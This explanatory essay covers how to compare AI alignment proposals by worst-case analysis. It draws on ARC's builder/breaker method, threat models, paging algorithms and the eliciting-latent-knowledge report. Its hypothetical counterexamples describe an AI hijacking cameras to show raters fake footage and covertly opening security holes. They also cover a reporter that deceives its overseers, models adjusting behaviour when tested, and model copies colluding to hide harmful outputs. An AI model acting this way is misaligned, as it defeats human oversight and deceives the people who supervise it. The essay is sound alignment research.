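# Comparing AI alignment proposals against the same adversary in worst-case analysis

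## What does it mean to judge an alignment proposal by its worst case?

An alignment proposal is a method for training or supervising an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. In one well-known proposal, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that score well. In another, AI assistants point out things the raters missed. In worst-case analysis, the analyst looks for the most damaging model that the method might plausibly produce and rejects the method if that model would do serious harm, regardless of how the method performs with a typical model.

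Much of this work comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He previously led alignment research at OpenAI. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he invented the rating-based training described above while working there.

### Why good training results are not enough

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower its loss L, which measures its errors on a set of training examples D. They usually use gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. If two models f and g give the same output on every example in D, then L(f) = L(g), however much they disagree on other inputs.

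*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a toy case. An AI system runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot follow everything the machinery does. The developers therefore want a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train it on simple scenes in which people can tell what happened. A component that reports what the system has inferred about the diamond would do well on these scenes, but so would one that computes what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the system finds a plan that people cannot follow, such as swapping the diamond for a convincing fake. The second component then answers that the diamond is still there.

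It is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider the possibility that it would find the bad one reason enough to look for a better method. Much of their report describes attempted repairs and the cases in which they fail.

More testing before release helps less than one might hope. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Even without such awareness, rare failures are hard to catch. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) show in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Someone looking for the fault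 may find it much sooner, so Carlini and colleagues recommend analysing a system from an attacker's point of view even when nobody expects an attack.

### Threat models

"Worst case" means little until someone specifies which cases count. Security researchers do this with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker, or adversary, wants and can do. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses nearly the same division but lists "capabilities and access" instead of capabilities alone. Separating access from resources is useful for comparing alignment proposals, and gives four parts: goals, knowledge, access and resources.

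The adversary's goals determine what counts as a successful attack. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care far more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about harmless files flagged as malicious. The adversary's knowledge can range from almost nothing to a complete description of the system, including its training data and defences. Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge a very strong assumption, and say that analysts make it mainly to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Access covers what the adversary can reach, which may be the training data, the source code, the model's parameters, or only the window into which users type. Resources are the adversary's tools, time, computing power or number of attempts.

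Burglar-resistant doors are an everyday example. The European standard EN 1627 sorts doors, windows and shutters into six resistance classes, and BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, a page from a Swiss university's test laboratory, describes the burglar behind each class. In the lowest class, he uses small simple tools or kicks or shoulders the door. He has little time, avoids noise, and has no specific information about how strong the door is or what lies behind it. Two classes up, he brings a crowbar. In the top class, he is very experienced and well prepared, expects a large haul, does not worry about noise, and has a splitting maul and an angle grinder with a disc of up to 230 mm. The laboratory also takes the burglar's access into account, advising that products in the two lowest classes without glazing requirements be fitted at least three metres above any surface a person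 could stand on.

The adversary class is the set of adversaries that a threat model allows, here every burglar whose tools and time stay within the description. The capability bound is the most that any member of that set can do. For the top class of door, Austrian Standards' *Burglar-resistant security systems protecting against unbidden guests* puts the limit at 20 minutes of attack with electric power tools. According to the same page, these standards do not cover lock picking. A burglar who opens a top-class door with picks has exposed a real weakness in the house, but has not shown that the door fails its standard.

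Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to attacks on machine-learning systems. If the designers of an image classifier promise that it withstands changes up to a stated size, measured in a stated way, then an attack that succeeds only under a different measure is useful research but does not break the defence. Within the stated limits, the attacker should use everything known about the defence. An attack designed this way for the specific defence being tested is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation that lacks one to be of very limited use.

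They also argue that a defence with no threat model makes no scientific claim. Either its designers can dismiss every successful attack as one they never meant to stop, so nothing could refute them, or they promise safety against everything, which an attacker can refute by rewriting the network's parameters.

Saying that a method M is safe against a class of adversaries A means that M does not fail against any adversary in A. A single failure disproves the claim, and successes prove it only if they cover every adversary in A.

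The four parts also apply to an AI model that its developers have to guard against, but they are harder to specify. Its goal might be to keep a high rating while hiding what it did. Its knowledge might include the training method and the signs that distinguish a test from real use. Its access could be a camera feed or a network connection, and its resources could be the amount of computation it can use on a plan. A capability bound for such a model would have to specify how good its plans can get, which can't be determined from a list of its tools.

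### A round of builder and breaker

ARC's researchers find failing cases through a game. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the method produces clearly bad behaviour. One person can play both parts, and Christiano has said he alternates between them in his own research. An example he published earlier in 2021 shows how a round works.

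The builder proposes to train a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the finished system searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating. The breaker answers with a test case in which the predictive model captures how the world works more accurately than the raters do. The builder says the search should then return plans whose real results are as good as they look on video. The breaker responds that some plans could instead quietly gather resources, take over the cameras and show the raters fake footage. The search would select such a plan because fake footage can look better than any achievable future.

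The builder may now dispute the story and press for detail, such as how a plan would get past the raters. The breaker might answer that the plan changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody recognises, and includes a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the added detail contradicts itself or known facts, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another method.

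A worst-case judgment depends on which stories of failure the breaker may tell. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rules out a training method if anyone can tell even one "plausible story" in which it produces such an AI. He also rules out a method if there is a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive, meaning that using it costs much more than training the same system without it.

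"Plausible" is a much weaker requirement here than "likely". Christiano did not know whether or when the camera story would come true, but he counted it because it contradicted nothing he knew about the world. In the discussion under the essay, he says he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not, which he calls a low bar. One of his own stories failed to meet it because it had an AI simulate the physical world in fine detail, including the computer running the simulation, which no computer can do. He dropped that version, then found that a less extreme one caused the same trouble. He also lets a builder reject a story whose model is too weak to be worth worrying about, which sets a minimum for the imagined model's abilities. He sets no written maximum beyond what consistency and known facts impose. When a reader asked where plausibility ends, Christiano replied that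 it lies on a spectrum and needs no firm line.

Christiano chose this demanding standard partly for convenience. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and simple imaginary models are easier to reason about than real ones. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a method that works on AI of human ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent a replacement. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method that meets the standard at 25–50%. He still had no such method in November 2026, when Patel reported his view that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

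### Four reasons to assume the worst

People often object that a breaker's story is far-fetched. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has pointed out that the right reply depends on why one was assuming the worst, and that alignment researchers tend to conflate several reasons for doing so.

Sometimes an opponent chooses the case. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden traps. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions are harmful and would get past all ten, their rarity does not matter, because the AI is searching for them rather than picking at random. To dismiss such an action as far-fetched, an objector would have to show that no such search is going on, or that the harmful actions do not exist or are too hard to find.

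In other situations nobody is choosing, and most of the possibilities happen to be bad. Some researchers expect training to produce a misaligned model because they believe that most models which do well in training are misaligned. To answer the objection, they have to explain why fewer than half of the models that training might produce are safe. If half were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half.

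A third motive is to find a general solution. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message because a scheme that survives this assumption also works in milder conditions. Most messages have no such reader. Someone with this motive can agree that the worst case is unlikely and still plan for it. To change their mind, a critic would have to show that the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve.

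The remaining reason is that effort does the most good in scenarios where success and failure are about equally likely. Suppose the probability of success is p = 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)), where a is the amount of progress on alignment and d is the difficulty of the problem. Then p rises with a at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the odds are even and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so a small amount of progress adds about 25 times as much to p in the even case. A researcher who thinks that things will probably go well should therefore work on scenarios worse than the one they expect, even if these are unlikely. By the same formula, a researcher who expects failure should work on scenarios better than the one they expect. Both conclusions depend on the scenarios being equally crowded with other researchers and on progress being equally easy in each.

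Shlegeris noticed that he had been confusing the first two of these reasons. A misaligned model may search for weaknesses in the safeguards around it, whereas gradient descent just lowers the loss, regardless of whether the resulting model is dangerous. Suppose a training method has ten flaws, and each has an independent 1% chance of leading training to a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is a little under 10%, and repairing nine of the flaws brings it down to 1%. Now suppose instead that a dangerous model is already running and can find each of the ten holes in its safeguards. Closing nine of them achieves almost nothing, because the model will use the tenth. The risk from training therefore depends on how common bad outcomes are, while the risk from a dangerous model depends on whether any hole remains. This second risk arises only if training produces such a model.

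"The adversary" can therefore mean a model that is working against its developers, or the analyst's assumption that training turned out as badly as it could. ARC's counterexamples rely heavily on the second meaning. Christiano and colleagues say that the training method must not fail if a model happens to reason in the way a test case describes, however unlikely that reasoning is. This makes sense as a requirement on a general solution, though it would be hard to defend as a forecast of what gradient descent will do, and the cryptographer's answer fits here. The planner in the camera story is different because it actually searches through possible actions for whatever the raters will like best, and a convincing fiction is the sort of thing such a search finds.

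A breaker can refute a method with any plausible counterexample, without considering other methods. But to rank two methods, researchers have to test both against the same class of adversaries.

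## When does changing the adversary between proposals spoil the comparison?

For almost any two algorithms, each does better than the other on some inputs, so ranking them requires a way to reduce many results to one. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, describes the usual way, which is to compare each algorithm's worst performance on any input of a given size and prefer the algorithm whose worst is better. For example, MergeSort sorts a list of n items in time proportional to n log n, whatever their initial order. InsertionSort takes time proportional to n if the list is already sorted, but n² in the worst case, so MergeSort ranks higher.

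Researchers can rank alignment proposals in the same way. Let A be the adversary class and let u(p, a) be the outcome when proposal p faces adversary a, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The worst-case value of p is then

V(p) = min over a in A of u(p, a).

Proposal P ranks above proposal Q if V(P) is greater than V(Q).

In the sorting example, the size of the list corresponds to A in the formula. Ignoring constant factors, MergeSort takes about 20 million steps on a million items, and InsertionSort takes at most 10,000 steps on a hundred items. These counts don't show that InsertionSort is faster, because the lists differ in length. InsertionSort could take a trillion steps on a million items.

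With alignment proposals the mismatch is harder to see. Suppose an analyst tests P against one class, A_P, and Q against another, A_Q. If V(p; A) is the worst-case value of p against class A, the difference between the two results splits into two parts:

V(P; A_P) − V(Q; A_Q) = [V(P; A_P) − V(Q; A_P)] + [V(Q; A_P) − V(Q; A_Q)].

The first bracket compares the proposals against a single class of adversary. The second involves only Q and measures how much Q's result depends on the adversary. The whole difference may come from the second. If P and Q were the same method under two names, the first bracket would be zero but the second might not be, so the method could rank above or below itself.

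Testing against different classes does not always ruin a ranking. Adding adversaries to a class can lower a worst-case value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose that A_P contains everything in A_Q and more, and that P still gets the higher value. Then

V(P; A_Q) ≥ V(P; A_P) > V(Q; A_Q) ≥ V(Q; A_P),

so P beats Q against either class. A door that survives the top-class burglar's angle grinder is better than one that gives way to a shoulder, even though the tests differed. The comparison fails when the proposal that faced the stronger class comes out worse, because the extra adversaries may explain the result. It can also fail when each class contains adversaries that the other lacks.

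### Changing the attack without changing the class

The adversary that does the most damage to P is usually not the one that does the most damage to Q. Similarly, a list in reverse order is about the worst input for InsertionSort but is not a hard one for MergeSort. In every worst-case analysis, the chosen input depends on the algorithm. Roughgarden calls this the "Murphy's Law" model of data and considers it rather paranoid outside security. The analyst still chooses from the same set of inputs for every algorithm.

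Using the same attack on every proposal would be a mistake because it would favour any proposal the attack was not designed for. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each proposal, avoid this, as experiments on image classifiers have shown.

Attacks from a single class can contradict each other. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses wireheading, in which an AI trained by reward takes control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. If a plan assumes that the AI will not wirehead, the breaker asks what happens if it does, and if a plan relies on wireheading, the breaker asks what happens if it doesn't. Researchers claim only that reward signals cannot rule out wireheading, though Demski can see why a newcomer to this literature might think they confidently expect it. Nobody knows whether training will produce an AI that wireheads, so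 the class contains both kinds, and the breaker may pick either. If the breaker used a wireheading AI to reject one plan and then declared such AIs impossible when judging a rival plan, that would change the class.

One can check a ranking of P and Q by asking whether the adversary that broke P was also allowed against Q, and vice versa. That adversary need not actually have attacked Q.

Refuting P alone does not require this check, because P fails if any allowed adversary defeats it. That remains true even if P's supporters are right that the critic was easier on Q.

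Ranking proposals by whether they have been refuted can be unfair even when they nominally face the same class of adversaries, because critics may have searched harder for attacks on one of them. The worst outcome anyone has found for Q is only an upper bound on V(Q), and if few people have looked, the true value may be much lower. So if someone has refuted P and nobody has refuted Q, that alone doesn't show that Q is the better proposal to work on.

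A commenter under Demski's essay complains of a similar problem, using the example of training an AI by simply rewarding it for approaching a diamond. Depending on the details of training, the AI might come to value diamonds, or it might learn to model the process that hands out rewards. In the commenter's experience, a breaker points to the second possibility, everyone concludes that basic reward training is hopeless, and they move on to something much more complicated without finding out which details determine the outcome. The reply was that a builder is free to answer the breaker with this argument, and that people should return to rejected proposals when the others get stuck. The complaint applies to the decision to prefer the complicated scheme, which may not have faced an equally determined breaker, but it does not save simple reward training from a worst-case refutation.

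### Two proposals and two powers

Suppose developers are choosing between two ways of supervising a model. Under P, people examine a random sample of its outputs carefully and penalise any harm they find. Assume this works unless the model can predict which outputs they will check. Under Q, a second copy of the model reviews every output and reports harmful ones to people. Assume this works unless the copies can coordinate, in which case the reviewer doesn't report the harmful outputs.

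Each row of the table below is a capability bound, so the model may have only the powers listed. "Holds" means that the worst model within the bound does no serious harm.

| Powers the model may have | P: random checks | Q: review by a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Holds | Holds |
| Predicting the checks | Fails | Holds |
| Coordinating with copies | Holds | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

An analyst who assumes the model has both powers when examining P and neither when examining Q will find that P fails and Q holds. A colleague who does the reverse will find the opposite. Neither has made a mistake about either method, but P and Q tie if the model has both powers or neither, so both rankings come entirely from using different adversaries for P and Q.

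An evaluator can easily change the adversary between proposals without bad faith. Someone who has spent months on random checks will have thought of many clever ways to predict them, and may assume a very capable model when judging them. The same person may assume a model like today's when judging review by a copy, because they have read one encouraging experiment.

The proposals do differ in the two middle rows. If models can predict the checks but cannot coordinate, Q is the better choice, and an analyst could support that choice by testing whether separate copies can agree on what to hide. The disagreement would then be about which row describes the models that developers will actually have. Since neither of these abilities includes the other, the rows are only partly ordered, and a single scale of model strength would not settle which proposal is better.

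### The paging problem

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in the theory of caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds up to k blocks of data, called pages. The other pages stay in slow memory. A page fault occurs when a program requests a page that is not in the cache. The computer must then fetch that page and, if the cache is full, evict another. The paging problem is to choose which pages to evict so that faults are rare, without knowing what the program will request next.

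Theorists compare an algorithm with the optimal algorithm, which is given every future request in advance and evicts the page whose next use is furthest away. The algorithm's competitive ratio is the largest factor by which its number of page faults can exceed the optimal algorithm's over a long run, so a lower ratio is better.

If a cache holds 100 pages and a program uses 101, an adversary facing a deterministic algorithm can work out which page is missing and request it every time. Every request then causes a fault, while the optimal offline algorithm faults at most once per 100 requests. No deterministic algorithm can therefore have a competitive ratio below 100. LRU, which evicts the least recently used page, achieves exactly 100.

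Random choices can help a paging algorithm a great deal. *Competitive Paging Algorithms* presents the marking algorithm, which marks each page when the program requests it and evicts a random unmarked page when it needs room. If every page in the cache is marked and the program requests a page that isn't there, the algorithm erases the marks and starts a new round.

Suppose the adversary cannot see these random choices. The first request of a round causes a fault, and the page that leaves the cache is equally likely to be any of 100. The adversary's next guess at the missing page therefore succeeds with probability 1/100. After that the probability is 1/99, then 1/98, and so on up to 1/2. The expected number of faults in the round is

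1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2,

against one for the optimum. This sum is the 100th harmonic number, H₁₀₀. If the program uses more than 101 pages, the paper guarantees a ratio of at most 2H_k, or about 10.4 for this cache. It also proves that no randomised algorithm can do better than H_k.

An adversary who can see the random choices simply requests the missing page every time, as before. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, therefore distinguish three types of adversary:

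- An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must write down all the requests before it makes any random choices.
- An adaptive online adversary sees each eviction before making the next request. It also has to run a cache of its own on the same requests, choosing its evictions as it goes, and its faults replace the optimum's in the ratio.
- An adaptive offline adversary also sees each eviction, but waits until the end to choose its own evictions and then chooses them optimally.

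Ben-David and colleagues prove that if some randomised algorithm achieves a given ratio against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic algorithm does too. They treat the requests and evictions as a game. If the adversary can force a win, it beats every deterministic algorithm, and hence every random mixture of them. Otherwise, the algorithm has a reply in each position that prevents the adversary from forcing a win, and always giving such a reply is a deterministic method. It follows that for a cache of 100 pages, no randomised algorithm can have a ratio below 100 against this adversary.

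The following table gives competitive ratios for k = 100. RANDOM is a simpler algorithm that evicts a page chosen uniformly at random from the cache.

| Algorithm | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive offline adversary |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 100 | 100 |
| RANDOM | At most 100 | About 519 |
| Marking | At most 10.4 | At least 100 |

RANDOM's ratio is at most 100 against the adversary that marking faced, so more than four-fifths of its 519 comes from the change of adversary. Comparing that 519 with marking's 10.4 would therefore overstate marking's advantage, making it look 50 times better. Comparing marking's 10.4 with LRU's 100 is safe, whichever column the 100 came from, because an adversary can predict everything LRU does without watching it.

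Researchers in this field now usually name the adversary when they state the ratio. For example, *Optimal Online Algorithms for File-Bundle Caching and Generalization to Distributed Caching* (2020) repeats the 2H_k result and specifies an oblivious adversary in the same sentence.

### The defender's resources and assumptions

A comparison can also go wrong on the defender's side. In *Resource Augmentation*, Roughgarden (2020) compares LRU with a cache of k pages to an optimum with only h. LRU's ratio is then at most k/(k − h + 1). With k = 100, the bound is 100 if the optimum has the same cache and 2 if it has room for 51 pages, though LRU is the same in both cases. Roughgarden raises the objection that this compares apples with oranges, and answers that designers can use the result as a recipe, by finding the cache size at which the optimum performs well enough and then roughly doubling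 it.

The method is sound, but it would be misleading to compare LRU's ratio of 2 with a ratio of 100 for FIFO, which evicts the page that entered the cache first. LRU's 2 assumes that the optimum has a smaller cache. With equal caches, LRU and FIFO both have a ratio of 100, and their ratios stay equal if the optimum's cache shrinks by the same amount in both calculations.

Extra resources can also reverse a ranking. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) describes a network in which any road may turn out to be up to 50% longer than planned. The adversary can lengthen one road by the full 50% or split that increase among several. The traveller may be able to protect one road, which limits its increase to 10% and leaves the adversary 40% for another. The table shows the worst-case lengths of two routes from A to B, calculated from the road lengths in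 the paper.

| Route | No protection | Longest road protected |
|---|---|---|
| A–E–C–B | 127.3 | 108.1 |
| A–E–F–G–H–B | 110.15 | 109.15 |

If no road can be protected, the route through F, G and H is much better. If the traveller can protect a road on either route, the one through C is slightly better. Both rankings are fair, but protecting a road on only one route would mean comparing budgets as well as routes.

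For P and Q, the budget is mostly human reviewers' time. If either safeguard is enough to stop a harmful output, using both fails only when the model has both powers. The combination therefore looks better than P or Q alone, but it also uses a larger budget. A fairer comparison would give P or Q alone the combined budget and see whether the extra budget helps as much as adding the other safeguard.

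The adversary's options may sometimes legitimately depend on the proposal, as the roads also show. Protecting a road reduces what can go wrong on it, and Nohadani and Sharma build this into the set of possible road lengths. The comparison remains fair because one rule, written in advance, determines what protection does on every road. Similarly, P might include keeping the schedule of checks on a computer that the model cannot reach. If this stops the model from predicting the checks, P should get credit for it. The analyst can start with the same class of models for every proposal and count the precaution's effect as part of the outcome u(p, a). P's supporters then need evidence that the precaution works, and Q's supporters may ask for the money to try a similar precaution, such as training the two copies separately to make it harder for them to coordinate.

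Proposals should also be allowed the same helpful assumptions. If P's supporters may assume that human reviewers never get tired, Q's supporters should be able to assume it too. Demski suggests counting how many of a safety argument's assumptions could be false without the argument failing. For example, if a plan has three assumptions and three separate arguments for its safety, each using a different pair of assumptions, then any one assumption can be false and one argument will still hold. Demski warns that people can easily inflate this count by accepting weaker arguments.

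### Isolated demands for rigor

Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) describes the same mistake in ordinary arguments. In it, the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, is a cattle thief in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he argues that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow is no longer the one they owned. He doesn't apply this argument to his own money, which he expects the bank to return.

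Another of Alexander's examples, closer to research, is an official reviewing studies of the minimum wage. He rejects a favourable study because its statistical threshold is too lax. When the economists return with stronger statistics, he asks for a randomised trial, and when they bring him one, he worries about unpublished results. He then accepts an unfavourable study of six restaurants in Ohio whose result is not even statistically significant. Each of his objections was reasonable, but he is wrong to conclude that the minimum wage is harmful, because he held the two sides to different standards.

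Alexander doesn't object to a statistician who finds almost everything insufficiently rigorous, as long as critics are equally willing to apply their argument to everything else. For alignment proposals, this means testing Q against the same model that defeated P, with all its abilities. If a model is capable enough to predict random checks, it might well be able to coordinate with its copies, in which case Q fails too.

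LessWrong's *fully general counterargument* defines the term as an argument that someone can use to dismiss any conclusion they dislike. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes telling a man that clever people are good at arguing themselves into false beliefs. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of doing that, without identifying any particular flaw.

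In alignment, the usual objection is that a sufficiently intelligent model would find a way around the method. People can say this without knowing anything about the method, and it may be true. But if A contains an adversary that reduces every proposal to the worst possible outcome, V(p) is the same for all of them, so they tie. A critic who raises the objection against P but leaves it out when discussing Q is also making an isolated demand for rigor.

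Algorithms can have different ratios even against a strong adversary. Against the adaptive offline adversary, LRU has a ratio of 100 and RANDOM has a ratio of 519. But with no limit on the sequence of requests, LRU and FIFO both have a ratio of k, as does an algorithm that empties the whole cache whenever it fills up. In practice, LRU typically causes fewer faults than FIFO because programs tend to request the same pages again soon.

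Testing proposals against the same class of adversaries does not guarantee a useful ranking. The simplex method, a standard way to solve many optimisation problems, takes exponential time on some contrived examples. The ellipsoid method never does, so it ranks higher on worst-case time, even though simplex is far faster in practice.

For paging, Roughgarden describes a remedy that limits the requests in the same way for every algorithm. Any n consecutive requests may include at most f(n) different pages. If f(n) is the square root of n, rounded up, 100 consecutive requests can include at most ten different pages. Worst-case guarantees for these sequences can distinguish LRU from FIFO.

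## Did ARC's builder-breaker work hold every proposal to the same adversary?

The fullest public record of the builder-breaker game is ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In it, Christiano and colleagues describe a simple training method and eight attempts to improve on it, with a counterexample to each. Some of the counterexamples look incompatible, since one method fails if the model is enormous and another fails if the model is simple. If no model could be both, ARC would have rejected the two methods because of different adversaries, and combining them might have worked.

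### The SmartVault

The running example is the vault described earlier, which ARC calls the SmartVault. As in the camera story, a model, which ARC calls the predictor, forecasts the video that would follow each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence that people would rate best. Another component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computations to answer people's questions.

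To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

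The honest reporter, called the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and gives its location in the person's terms. The dishonest one, called the human simulator, uses only the video and actions from the predictor to work out what a person would believe. Both match the labels for simple scenes, so those labels can't be used to distinguish them.

### Better training data

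Three of the eight methods look for scenes that the human simulator would get wrong and for which the developers know the right answer.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred security holes that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that they were used, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the scene wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred holes, gets it right and does as well in training as the direct translator. It fails later, when the system finds an attack that no person could have thought of, perhaps one that uses an obscure fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory.

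The builder might then try to teach people such facts. AI assistants would help them run experiments and weigh arguments, and the builder would use debate or another form of scalable oversight (methods by which weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger models) to keep the assistants honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent may pick up knowledge that people could acquire only with far more computation, even with help. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might need much more computation to train.

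Imitative generalization is meant to avoid this expense. It searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most help them predict the videos. The breaker replies that the best picture may not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. People would then predict the videos very well but be unable to label anything else.

### Penalties on the reporter

The other five methods add a penalty to the loss so that training favours the direct translator even if both reporters answer every training question correctly.

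The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, the translator may need very complicated rules to find the people in the room. The human simulator does not grow, because its size depends only on the people.

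A penalty on computation time relies on the simulator having to redo a person's reasoning for each question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up in an enormous predictor also takes a long time, and the training questions may require only easy reasoning from people. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, since someone might devise training questions that make the simulator's work hard enough.

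The builder can also penalise the reporter for using "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and an honest reporter shouldn't need to wait for it. But a robber might first tamper with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers with what people will believe can therefore finish earlier than an honest one.

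The next penalty applies to reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator is specific to its predictor. It might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would mean nothing in another predictor. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with many. In the contest discussion described below, ARC illustrated the idea with a predictor that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If a reporter works with only eight predictors, someone who has the reporter needs just three more bits to identify the predictor. This saving would partly offset the translator's length. The breaker responds with a human simulator that has memorised its predictor and outputs nonsense when attached to any other. Memorising adds little to the simulator's length if the predictor has a short description.

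The last penalty is for answers that are inconsistent across scenes. Suppose a harmless-looking action has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really saving the diamond. People don't understand the action, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. Whenever it does, the human simulator treats tampering and a real rescue as equally likely. Over many scenes, it reports each about 25% of the time but hardly ever both, although two independent events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers don't have this suspicious pattern.

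A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but only if it could predict the direction of people's errors. Christiano and colleagues suggest it could do this with a model of intermediate size. If the human network has N variables and the predictor has a trillion times N, a network with 2N variables might detect most human errors and still need little enough compute to run many times.

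The table lists what each counterexample requires.

| Method | What the counterexample requires | What this concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | The system can use facts that no person knows | Model |
| AI-assisted science | People can't learn those facts within the budget | Defender's compute |
| Optimal Bayes net | The best predictions come from unfamiliar concepts | Model |
| Complexity penalty | The predictor is very large | Model |
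| Computation-time penalty | The predictor is very large, and human reasoning about the training questions is easy | Model and human |
| Downstream penalty | The predictor can foresee what people will believe before it knows the truth | Model |
| Many-predictors penalty | The predictor has a short description | Model |
| Inconsistency penalty | A reporter can cheaply pass every check that people can apply | Human and model |

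### Can a predictor be both huge and simple?

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor can be very large and still have a short description if it applies the same few rules over and over. For example, a model of low-level physics may track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same laws.

They work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor uses these rules to model every cell, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They have learned to recognise a few kinds of object, including one of size five that moves diagonally.

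To say whether an object is in a certain place, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern and compare it with the grid cell by cell. The space and time this takes grow in proportion to the number of cells in the object. The human simulator needs only the rules of thumb people use to recognise objects, which grow more slowly. So if the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter and faster than the translator, while the predictor still follows the same three rules.

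The predictor also needs some model of the grid's starting state, which the appendix leaves as an unspecified function. In a world with people, that model is far from simple because it includes everything the predictor has learned about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added complexity makes the penalty work. They argue that both reporters capture how people answer questions, so the translator gains no advantage from this part of the predictor, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

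The example answers the simplest version of the charge, because "large" refers to the number of variables and "simple" to the length of the description. But it doesn't show that all the counterexamples are compatible, because the analysis covers only the reporters' length and running time. It doesn't check whether the same predictor would also predict people's beliefs early, or whether an intermediate model that needs little compute would be good enough to get past the consistency checks.

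The intermediate model is supposed to catch most human errors with a network only twice the size of the human one, even though the predictor is supposed to know about attacks far beyond human understanding. A reader objected that such a model would miss the most exotic attacks, and that the checks would then expose the dishonest reporter. The reply was that a predictor a trillion times larger may not be much better at predicting, and that the biggest human errors are probably also the easiest to find. This is possible, but it adds an assumption about how knowledge grows with size, which the Game of Life example doesn't test.

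Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and data, and treat an action as unsafe if any reporter mentioned tampering. This is a sensible precaution if different penalties fail in different situations, but it doesn't protect against a predictor that defeats all of them.

### The 2022 contest

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new methods. Its rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, combine the awkward assumptions into one list of nine features. Entrants had to propose a method that worked in a situation with all nine at once, or argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. So anyone who believed that ARC had been using incompatible adversaries could have entered that argument.

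Six of the features describe the two Bayes nets, including the predictor's size, its short description and how early it can foresee people's beliefs. The other three concern tampering. For instance, people may have no way to discover it afterwards, because the system has replaced everything they can observe with a convincing simulation.

One feature is that the human network is simpler than the predictor's, and another is that the predictor's network has a description simpler than the human network. The gap can be arbitrarily large in both cases. These features are compatible if "simpler" means fewer variables in the first and a shorter description in the second. ARC advised anyone proposing a new penalty to have in mind at least one concrete case with all the features, and to confirm that the penalty favoured the direct translator there.

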